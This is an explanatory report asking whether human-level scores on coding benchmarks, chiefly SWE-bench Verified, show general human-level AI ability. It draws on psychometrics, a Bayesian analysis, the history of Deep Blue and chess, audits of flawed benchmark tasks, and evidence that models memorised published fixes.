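# Does human-level performance on software engineering benchmarks show general human-level ability in AI?

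## The inference and what it assumes

A software engineering benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, such as repairing a fault in an existing program, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of tasks a system completes. On many of these benchmarks, the best systems now match or beat skilled programmers, and some people infer that AI has reached general human-level ability. Whether they are right depends on how closely programming ability is tied to other abilities, which may differ between machines and people.

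Prominent people in the industry already make the broader claim. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, stated that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so their claims cannot be checked.

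### From a score to general parity

Spelled out, the inference from programming has three steps:

1. An AI system gets a high score on a software engineering benchmark.
2. Therefore it does software engineering at a human level.
3. Therefore it has reached general parity: it matches a well-educated adult across the whole range of human cognitive abilities.

"Human level" means little unless the claim specifies which humans, and under which conditions. The comparison could be with engineers who have worked on a program for years, or with people who are seeing it for the first time and have an hour to work. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort are allowed.

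This report takes its definition of general parity from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results. The ten are mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, auditory processing, working memory, and the storage and the retrieval of long-term memories. Each counts for 10% of a total score, and 100% is parity. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Those totals are dated, but GPT-5's result still shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. It earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning new things and retain them. Such a profile,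 far above people in some abilities and below them in others, is often called "jagged".

Hendrycks and colleagues do not include software engineering in their list of ten abilities. They deliberately left out specialised, economically valuable know-how to measure the abilities underlying it. In their scheme, a programming score is therefore only indirect evidence about reasoning, working memory and the other listed abilities.

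How much an uneven profile matters depends on how abilities are combined into an overall judgement. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate ability in every domain, because in people an extreme deficit in any one domain usually causes serious impairment. On that view, skill at coding cannot make up for a missing memory. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a related claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions that count task performance. It did not pass under definitions based on a profile of abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and economic definitions left the matter undecided because there was too little evidence that the systems replace labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring,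 so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. It does show that the claim sounds impressive because it compares AI with a well-educated adult, while the evidence for it is a count of tasks done, which is a more lenient standard.

Inferring human-level engineering ability from a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers claim. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the capabilities themselves. He notes that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a mathematics benchmark. In programming, too, a leaked answer or a careless check can raise a system's score without improving its ability.

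Better tests can make benchmark scores a more reliable measure of software engineering ability, but they cannot justify the further inference to general human-level ability. Even a flawless test would measure only software engineering, so that inference needs some reason to think that human-level software engineering comes with human-level ability in other areas.

### Correlation, level and cause

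People who infer general ability from programming ability may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

The correlation claim is that AI models that program better also do better on other tests. The level claim is that a model that has reached human level in programming has also reached it in other areas. The causal claim is that programming ability will lead to general ability, perhaps because practice at coding improves reasoning in general, or because systems that write good software speed up the building of better systems.

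The correlation claim can be true while the level claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a programming test and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test of learning from experience, and that skilled people score 75 on both. The correlation between the two tests is perfect. Two of the models beat people at programming, but the best model is still 25 points short of them at learning. Correlation depends on the models' order and the spacing between them, so researchers have to measure the human score on each test separately. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They grant that models trained on the same data often keep their ranking when researchers swap one dataset for another, but say that a model's standing relative to people on one task may not carry over to the next.

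The causal claim does not depend on the other two. A system that is far below human level in half of the ten abilities could still speed up the research that later closes those gaps. Likewise, evidence that training on code improves other skills, or that AI speeds up AI research, is weak evidence that any current system has reached human level. The inference depends on the level claim, but most of the readily available data are about correlation.

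### Why the inference works fairly well for people

People often assume that a good programmer is a clever person, and a long line of data supports this. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a study of "General Intelligence" in which he compared how schoolchildren ranked in different subjects. At one preparatory school he had rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch discrimination, the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. Every pair correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for music and pitch, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all draw, in different degrees, on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

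Psychologists use the term "general factor" for the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation when scores on many different tests rise and fall together. Spearman reported such positive correlations in 1904, and later studies have repeatedly found them. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, which leaves about half of the differences between people to narrower abilities and measurement error. Spearman recognized the limits of his result. He remarked in a footnote that the best musician in the school did not rank at all high intellectually, and that "a correlation does not state any absolute coincidence between two faculties".

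Psychologists still disagree about what the factor is. Many treat it as a real capacity that causes people to do well or badly on all the tests. Others treat it as an index computed from the scores, and explain the correlations by saying that different tests use some of the same mental processes, or that abilities help one another develop during childhood. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls the causal capacity psychological g and the statistical index psychometric g. If one capacity drives success everywhere, an AI system's high score in one area is good evidence that it has that capacity. But if the factor only summarises how abilities happen to overlap in humans, there is no reason to expect the same overlap in a system built differently.

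Programming fits the human pattern well. *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 36 young adults with no programming experience took ten 45-minute Python lessons. Beforehand, the researchers tested the participants' reasoning, memory, language aptitude and numeracy, and recorded their brain activity at rest. Afterwards, each participant wrote a rock-paper-scissors game, which three raters marked, and answered 50 multiple-choice questions. The researchers also measured how fast each person moved through the lessons, and the fastest went about two and a half times as quickly as the slowest.

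Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles, correlated 0.71 with the quality of the game code. When one statistical model included all the predictors, fluid reasoning and working memory together explained 34% of the variance in outcomes on average, language aptitude 17%, the brain recordings 10% and numeracy 2%. Numeracy had looked much more important on its own, with a correlation of 0.54 with code quality, but nearly all of its predictive power overlapped with that of the other measures. The sample was only 36 people, who were still beginners after seven and a half hours of lessons. Still, the result supports the everyday view that someone who picks up programming quickly probably reasons well about other things. But it concerns how fast people learn from scratch, and a benchmark score doesn't show how a system acquired its skill.

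Psychologists have also long checked scores on cognitive ability tests against supervisors' ratings of job performance. A 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) broke that figure down in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The average correlation in the underlying studies was 0.28, and allowing for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36. The rise from 0.36 to 0.51 came from a correction for range restriction. Employers have already turned away some of the weaker applicants, so the people they hire differ less in ability than the applicants did, and this narrower spread lowers the correlation.

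But employers in those studies had not used the test scores in hiring. A correction that large would make sense only if whatever employers did use had correlated at least 0.80 with the test, and the highest such correlations found by Sackett and colleagues were around 0.50. They dropped the correction, included jobs of every level of complexity and European data, and arrived at 0.31. A later analysis limited to studies from this century, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), covered 153 samples and 40,740 people and found a lower figure, 0.22. However, *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends range corrections for studies of existing employees and disputes that the true figure is much lower than earlier work reported.

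Correlation is symmetric, so these figures also limit what one can infer about a person's general ability from their work. If someone performs two standard deviations above average at their job, roughly the top 2%, the best estimate of their general ability, assuming a linear relationship, is about 1 standard deviation above average with a correlation of 0.51, about 0.6 with 0.31, and about 0.4 with 0.22. The figures cover jobs of all kinds, and programming may well depend more on reasoning than most.

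The correlations do not capture everything behind our confidence in people. All these studies compare human beings with one another, and human beings share a set of basic abilities. Even the slowest learner in a Python course can usually recall yesterday's lesson, follow a conversation and recognise a face. We assume an excellent programmer has these abilities because the programmer is a person, not because we infer them from the code. For human beings the level claim rests mostly on these shared abilities, and a programming score cannot establish that a machine has them.

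### Why the pattern may not carry over

Sühr and colleagues compare using human tests on AI to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well show a number, but that number would not mean what it means for a person.

The technical name for what is missing is measurement invariance. Tests aim at a latent ability, one that nobody can observe directly and that researchers estimate from scores. In the simplest model, which Sühr and colleagues set out, the score on item *i* of a test is

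X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

where ξ (xi) is the latent ability, λ_i is how strongly the item responds to it, α_i is a constant that makes the item easier or harder, and ε_i is noise. A test is invariant for a group *g* if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level *y* of the ability, where F is the distribution of scores. In words, two test-takers with the same underlying ability must have the same chances of every score, whichever group they belong to. If that fails, equal scores no longer imply equal ability.

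This assumption might fail for code. Suppose a task calls for a well-known algorithm with a small twist. Most people who solve it have to work out the twist, so success is a fair sign of reasoning. A model trained on hundreds of similar solutions could produce the answer with much less reasoning. In the equation, α_i would be larger for models, because the item is easier for them at the same level of reasoning, and λ_i would probably be smaller.

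Most of the direct evidence that human tests can fail on language models comes from personality and attitude tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a study in which three language models answered a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, an effect of up to 1.5 scale points. Their answers also did not group into the five traits found in human answers, even where a common check of internal consistency gave good results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of sexism, racism and morality tests on 17 models. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and in some cases the correlation was negative.

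These results are limited evidence about coding benchmarks because they come from questionnaires, which ask for self-descriptions. A model cannot pass a coding benchmark by agreeing with everything, since its program has to run correctly. The results show that invariance can break down between people and models, but not how badly it breaks down for tests of ability. Sühr and colleagues extend the concern to benchmarks mainly by argument, and they ask researchers to test for invariance before interpreting a score as evidence of a human trait.

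Even with a sound test, a correlation found in one population may not hold in another, because it depends on what makes the members of each population differ. This can change even within one country. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that in Austria, IQ scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations among the subtests weakened. AI models differ from one another for different reasons than people do. Krakauer points out that they are not independent draws from a natural population, since developers design each one to improve on the last, train them on overlapping text and optimise them against known benchmarks. Scores do rise together across models, but Kearns finds that the common factor behind them is often a proxy for model size.

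Spearman found a mild form of this problem in data from Columbia University, where the correlations were smaller and less orderly than among his schoolchildren. He attributed this to the students having chosen their subjects and spent their energy accordingly. To find the natural correlations, he wrote, one must look where pupils meet in every subject "on relatively equal terms". An AI developer that trains heavily on code similarly favors one subject over others.

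### The argument in probabilities

All of this comes down to one quantity, which is easiest to see in Bayesian form. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence:

P(parity | score) / P(no parity | score) = [P(parity) / P(no parity)] × [P(score | parity) / P(score | no parity)]

The left side is the posterior odds that a system has reached general parity, given its high programming score. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, before anyone saw the score. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often systems with parity get such a score than systems without it.

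The following numbers are invented. Suppose the prior probability of parity is 10%, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and suppose a system with parity would get the high score 95% of the time. The posterior probability of parity then depends on how often systems without parity get that score.

| P(score given no parity) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability of parity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | about 68% |
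| 20% | 4.75 | about 35% |
| 50% | 1.9 | about 17% |
| 90% | 1.06 | about 10% |

The score is the same in every row, but how strongly it supports human-level general ability depends on how often systems without that ability reach it. The hypothesis starts out unlikely and becomes probable if such systems almost never reach the score, but it stays unlikely if half of them do.

The 95% is a high estimate because most well-educated adults cannot program, so a system could match them in all ten abilities and still fail the test for lack of specialised knowledge. If only half of the systems with parity would pass, the 68% in the top row drops to about 53%.

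Adding more programming benchmarks does not help much either, because their results are not independent. If a system without parity passed the first benchmark because its developer trained it intensively on code, it will probably pass the others for the same reason, so the later results add little. Ten benchmarks with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 each would raise the 10% prior above 98% if their results were independent. Success at a task very different from programming would be stronger evidence than success on another programming benchmark.

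The dispute is over P(score | no parity), the probability that a system without general human-level ability would reach the score. People on both sides can accept the rest of the calculation. Someone who thinks this probability is low will say that real software engineering takes planning, an understanding of vague requests and the ability to learn an unfamiliar system, and that a machine without those would get stuck. Someone who thinks it is high will answer that enough training on code, where a computer can check each attempt automatically, can get a system through the test without most of the abilities a person would need. In a 2025 profile, GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not store new memories, which gives the second view some support, though only from one model in a different subject. A better estimate needs more cases in which a machine passed a test that had seemed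 to require general intelligence and someone then checked what else it could do.

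## Chess as an earlier test of general intelligence

From the 1950s onwards, several leading researchers expected that a machine would need something close to human intelligence to play chess at the highest level. In 1997, a computer that could only play chess beat the world champion.

### Two predictions about chess machines

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first chess programs. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In a 1958 paper, the three argued that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *An Example of Human Chess Play*, Newell and Simon attributed the game's favoured place in discussions of AI to its reputation in the West as "a pure contest of intellect".

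The number of possible move sequences in chess made their argument plausible. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side produces about 1.8 billion sequences. No computer of the 1950s could work through that many during a game. A successful program would have to notice the few promising moves and ignore the rest, as people seem to do. Simon thought this selectivity was central to human problem-solving in general, so a program that chose chess moves this way ought to show how people think about other things too.

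Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a bolder guess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. Programs that strong would be "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might well say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", or stop following a set of rules and look at the situation from outside, and that a program with this ability would use it for more than chess. The best programs of the time played like good amateurs, and Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded Hofstadter that they would never reach the top without the human ability to see a position as an instance of a general type.

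Hofstadter predicted what else a chess machine could do, much as people today infer general ability from programming ability. Newell, Shaw and Simon made a different kind of prediction, about what the builders of such a machine would learn about thought.

### Chess skill and cognitive ability in people

Both predictions were based on how people play chess. A strong player plans several moves ahead, remembers many patterns and judges positions that are too complicated to calculate. It was reasonable to think that these abilities would be useful elsewhere.

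*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated 0.24 with fluid reasoning, 0.25 with short-term memory, 0.24 with processing speed and 0.22 with acquired knowledge. On average, each of these abilities accounted for about 6% of the differences in skill. The correlation was higher for numerical ability, at 0.35, and lower for visuospatial ability, at 0.13.

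With a correlation of 0.24, a player whose chess skill is two standard deviations above the average of such a group would be expected to have reasoning ability about half a standard deviation above it. This link is weaker than the game's reputation suggests, and it may be weaker still among experienced players. Fluid reasoning correlated 0.32 with chess skill in samples with an average age under 18 but only 0.11 in adult samples, and 0.32 among players without an official ranking but 0.14 among ranked ones. The psychologist Anders Ericsson had argued that the link should weaken with experience, because years of practice build specialised mechanisms that gradually take over from general ability.

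The data cannot show that he was right. All the adults were ranked players and most of the young people were not, so age and skill are hard to separate. Researchers also used tournament ratings to measure the skill of ranked players, but almost always used a chess test for the others. And the ranked players' ratings varied less than chess players' ratings usually do, which lowers a correlation just as range restriction does among employees.

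Chess could still require a good deal of general ability even if the correlation among players is low. In the five studies that reported full IQ scores, players averaged about 120, against 100 in the general population. If nearly everyone who takes up the game seriously already has enough reasoning ability and memory for it, differences above that minimum might matter little. So Hofstadter could have been right that people need general ability to play chess well, but his prediction would still fail if a machine could play some other way.

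### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue, a computer IBM built to play chess, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, though it won the first game. It won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5.

Its basic method was to look ahead through possible moves and score the positions at the end of each line. The scoring rule, or evaluation function, adds up features of a position such as the balance of pieces and the safety of the king. In simplified form it is

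E(p) = w₁f₁(p) + w₂f₂(p) + … + wₙfₙ(p)

where p is the position, each f is a feature and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters. The program then works backwards from the scored positions. Where it is the machine's turn, it takes the move that leads to the highest value. Where it is the opponent's turn, it assumes the move that leads to the lowest. The value that comes back to the current position shows which move is best if both sides play well, as far as the evaluation function can tell.

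A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning makes this much faster. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of at least +1. It then considers another move and finds a reply that brings the score down to −2. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because that move is already worse than the first. With 35 moves per position, looking four moves ahead for each side means about 2.3 trillion final positions. Pruning can cut this to about 3 million in the best case. At 200 million positions a second, the full search would take about three hours and the pruned search a small fraction of a second. Newell and Simon were among several people who invented the technique independently, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

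Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, says in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that after the 1996 defeat the team doubled the system's size and speed and put much more knowledge of good and bad positions into special-purpose chips. The 1997 machine examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second.

Kasparov's 1996 victory had looked like support for Hofstadter. After that match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis observed in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game, finding and exploiting the machine's weaknesses. But Davis thought a later program might win anyway, and a year later one did. Campbell recalls that Kasparov could not use the same tricks again. The team had not given the machine the ability to step outside the game, but more speed and more chess knowledge had made up for that.

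None of this gave Deep Blue any ability beyond chess. Its move generator contained the rules of chess, its evaluation function measured features of chess positions, and its special chips did the same work faster. Looking ahead is a general technique, but it suits problems with few options at each step and a clear result. The philosopher John Searle pointed out at the time that chess players have perfect information, unlike people in football or war. Davis noted that even within chess, Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

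### A task can have more than one solution

Chess shows that a task can require general ability in people but not in machines. People have to be selective about which positions they examine because they cannot examine 200 million a second. The belief that great chess requires general intelligence held for players with human limits, but it stopped holding once computers could search that fast.

In terms of the earlier calculation, Hofstadter had assumed that a machine without general intelligence had almost no chance of becoming unbeatable at chess. Nobody had measured that chance, which seemed low because the known methods were failing and the only successful players were human. But not knowing of another method was poor evidence that none existed. Once a specialised method works, winning at chess is almost no evidence of a machine's other abilities.

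Simon admitted part of this in 1996, when he said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* that he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. He still considered what Deep Blue did to be thinking, because it combined search with an ability to discard useless moves. Hofstadter disagreed, saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said one can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings. Years later, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he still insisted that we learn nothing from Deep Blue about how people play, which counts against the hope that a chess machine would uncover the core of human thought.

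Deep Blue's mechanical method does not by itself show that it lacked general intelligence. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that the machine was unintelligent but rejected this reason for thinking so. He argued that any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a neuron looks as "blind" as a search program. He also used the aeroplane comparison, but to argue the opposite, that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies. McDermott thought the machine's failing was its narrowness, since it could not recognise a chess piece or hold a conversation about the game it had just won.

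McDermott's criterion is more useful here because general human-level ability depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. His argument also implies that training on code does not by itself rule out such ability in a language model.

### How far the comparison with language models holds

Language models are very different from Deep Blue by McDermott's test. A model that writes programs can also write essays, translate and prove theorems. It can explain checkmate and discuss poetry, so in one respect it resembles the program Hofstadter imagined in 1979 more than it resembles Deep Blue.

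The method is also different. Nobody could solve programming by examining every possibility, because even a 100-character program can take about 10^198 forms if each character is one of the 95 standard printable ones. Language models instead learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and code, and some of those patterns are useful for many tasks. Deep Blue showed that people can be wrong to assume a task can't be solved by a specialised method. Such a method may exist for programming, but Deep Blue's success does not show that it does.

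The breadth of language models therefore answers one serious objection to the inference, that a system with a high programming score might only be able to program. How much this helps depends on what other possibilities remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before any results come in, a system has a 10% chance of general parity, a 60% chance of being broad but uneven, and a 30% chance of only being able to program. If, as in the earlier table, the chance of a high programming score is 95% with parity and 50% without it, such a score raises the probability of parity to about 17%. If the system also writes and translates well, as any broad system would, this rules out a system that can only program and raises the probability of parity to about 24%. The remaining 76% is the probability that the system is broad but uneven, since such a system would produce the same results.

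The extra support also comes from the writing and translation, not the programming score. Someone who points to a model's other skills is testing for general ability directly rather than inferring it from programming. They should then test the whole range of abilities, including those at which the model may be weak. Writing, translation and theorem-proving are a poor sample of that range because all three consist of producing text. They reveal little about, for example, whether a model can keep learning from its own experience for months.

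A system can also have many skills that don't depend on one another. If an engineer put a chess engine, a translation program and a calculator in the same box, the box's chess rating would not show how well it translates. A language model is more integrated, since the same network does all the tasks. But developers can train it separately on code, mathematics and conversation, so its programming could improve a great deal while other abilities stay the same. Only experiments on training can settle how much the skills depend on one another.

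In a 2023 interview, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter described chess as the first in a series of goals that AI had reached, followed by Go, translation, answering difficult questions and even writing poetry. Deep Blue had led him to lower his opinion of chess in 1996, but by 2023 he was wondering whether the human mind was less complex than he had believed. He did not yet consider the models of the time more intelligent than people, because they made too many mistakes, but he thought this might change very soon.

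His change of mind points to a fair complaint about the argument from alternative solutions. A sceptic can use it after every success to conclude that the task did not need intelligence. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, anticipated this in 1996 when he asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be after chess, and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without triggering an audit. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the list of abilities, and the human score for each, before testing the machine. A system that then matched people on every item would have general parity, even if it reached each score by a method no human uses.

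## SWE-bench Verified: what a high score measures

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes it as the standard measure of progress in AI coding over the past two years. The top score has reached 96%, but the benchmark came without a direct comparison with people, such as the 1997 chess match in which Deep Blue played Kasparov, the best human player, under the same rules. Whether the score amounts to human-level engineering depends on where the tasks came from, how they are graded and how people would do on the same test.

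### From a GitHub issue to a score

People who use open-source software report faults and request features by filing issues on GitHub, a site that hosts the code of many such projects. To resolve an issue, someone changes the code and submits the change as a pull request, often with new tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the change.

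Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests with and without the rest of each change, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

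A model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix. It does not see the tests or the human solution. Once it has edited the code, a program runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check whether the edit resolves the issue. The regression tests, which already passed before the fix, check that the edit has not broken anything else. For a benchmark of N tasks,

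score = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if every test in both sets passes for task *i*, and 0 otherwise. A model that fixes nine-tenths of a problem gets nothing for it. Nobody reads the code either, and maintainers may reject a patch that passes.

In the original benchmark, the average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code. The human fix changes about 33 lines, in one or two files. Much of the work is therefore finding the few lines to change in a large, unfamiliar codebase.

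### How 1,699 problems became 500

Some of these tasks were unfair. In one, from the machine learning library scikit-learn, a user reported that the software ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a solution had to display a warning with the exact wording the contributors chose while discussing the fix, but the model never saw that discussion.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to fail a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either point or reported another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving roughly 540. For the final set of 500, OpenAI included as many of the most time-consuming tasks as it could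 and chose the rest at random.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Part of the increase came from Verified's smaller share of long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar length because the unfair ones had been removed.

### One task, from issue to verdict

Some unfair tasks remained after the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives pylint-4551 as an example. Pylint checks Python code, and a companion program, pyreverse, draws diagrams of how the code is organised. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The user gives a three-line example with a variable labelled as text and asks for the diagram to show the label.

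An engineer would find the code that builds the diagram, make it read the hint and print the result. There are many ways to do this. The person who wrote the real fix put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but the issue never mentions that function. If a solution uses another name or doesn't need a new function, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file. The task then counts as failed, even if the diagram is correct.

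A model can still pass by guessing the name, which is fairly ordinary, or by remembering the real fix, and the score is the same either way.

### The rise from 2% to 96%

| Date | System | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | original SWE-bench | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% |
| about August 2025 | best model | SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% |
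| February 2026 | best model | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 96.0% |

The last figure is an average over five trials from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, issued on 1 September, reports results on three other versions of SWE-bench and omits Verified.

Some of the rise in scores came from better tools. Claude 2 received a selection of files and had to write its edit without running anything. Later models work as agents inside a "scaffold", software that lets them open files, run commands and see the results. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller set called SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold, and 28.3% with a better one. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores improved significantly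 after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and usage limits in February 2026. A score therefore reflects the model's tools and usage limits as well as the model.

### What "human level" could mean here

Human-level performance could mean matching the people who fixed the original issues. They score 100% automatically, because Jimenez and colleagues built each task around a fix that passed the tests. But these contributors had two advantages that no model gets. They could discuss the problem with the maintainers, and the tests arrived in the same pull request as the fix.

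A fairer comparison would give engineers the issue and the code, hide the tests and set a time limit. Jimenez and colleagues tested only models, and OpenAI's announcement of the Verified set gives no score for people either. Claims that a model has passed human level on SWE-bench Verified therefore can't rest on a human score from the benchmark's makers. Anthropic says engineers verified that the 500 problems are solvable. This is true only in the sense that developers read each task and judged whether it was fair, without having to solve it.

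The developers estimated how long each fix would take. They put 196 of the 500 at under 15 minutes, 259 at between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 at more than an hour. Since about nine in ten are an hour's work or less by these estimates, even a perfect score would be evidence about small repairs, not about larger work such as designing a new system over several months.

The time estimates don't show what score a human would get, because they assume the engineer finds the solution. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks but did not give a percentage. The developers also had time to get to know each project before rating its tasks, and nobody timed an engineer doing the work.

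### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team then checked every problem the engineers reported.

Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required some detail of the original solution, as in pylint-4551. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the issue didn't mention. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs in the same function. The benchmark's description covered only one of them but the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested repair and failed. The remaining 5.1% had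 other faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 82 of them (59.4%) broken. It had picked tasks that a strong model found hard, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. At least 16.4% of the full 500 tasks are broken, and the share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. Even this minimum is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5 to 10% error rate.

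OpenAI called the 82 faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible "even for the most capable model or human to solve". If all 82 were impossible, no one could score above 83.6%, and the best score in February, 80.9%, was just below that. Five months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0%, failing only about 20 tasks per run. Even if all of those were faulty tasks, it passed about 62 of the 82.

Some of these tasks may have been more solvable than the auditors thought, and a stronger model may be better at guessing what the original programmer did. Or the model may have seen the answers. Either way, engineers given only the issue and the code would probably fail most of the 82 tasks. Claude Opus 5 might therefore outscore any group of engineers under equal conditions, and part of its lead would come from tasks that good engineering alone can't solve.

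### Models that remember the fixes

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because the issues and their fixes were public before the benchmark existed, and AI companies train on public code.

The first check found little sign that models did better on tasks they might have seen in training. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of 2023. Given the files that needed changing, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. But with scores this low, a difference would be hard to detect.

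OpenAI's 2026 evidence is much more direct. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django added this setting around version 4.1, which came out after the code it was working on.

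OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies over as many as 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a Django issue and its fix word for word when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code that a fix had removed. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of an issue, reproduced the exact condition that the fix had added. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for this in the worst cases and reviewed the published examples by hand.

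These tests show that the models had memorised some of the answers. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so it is unclear how much memorisation raised the scores. A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out without having seen it. OpenAI does say that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the issue left out.

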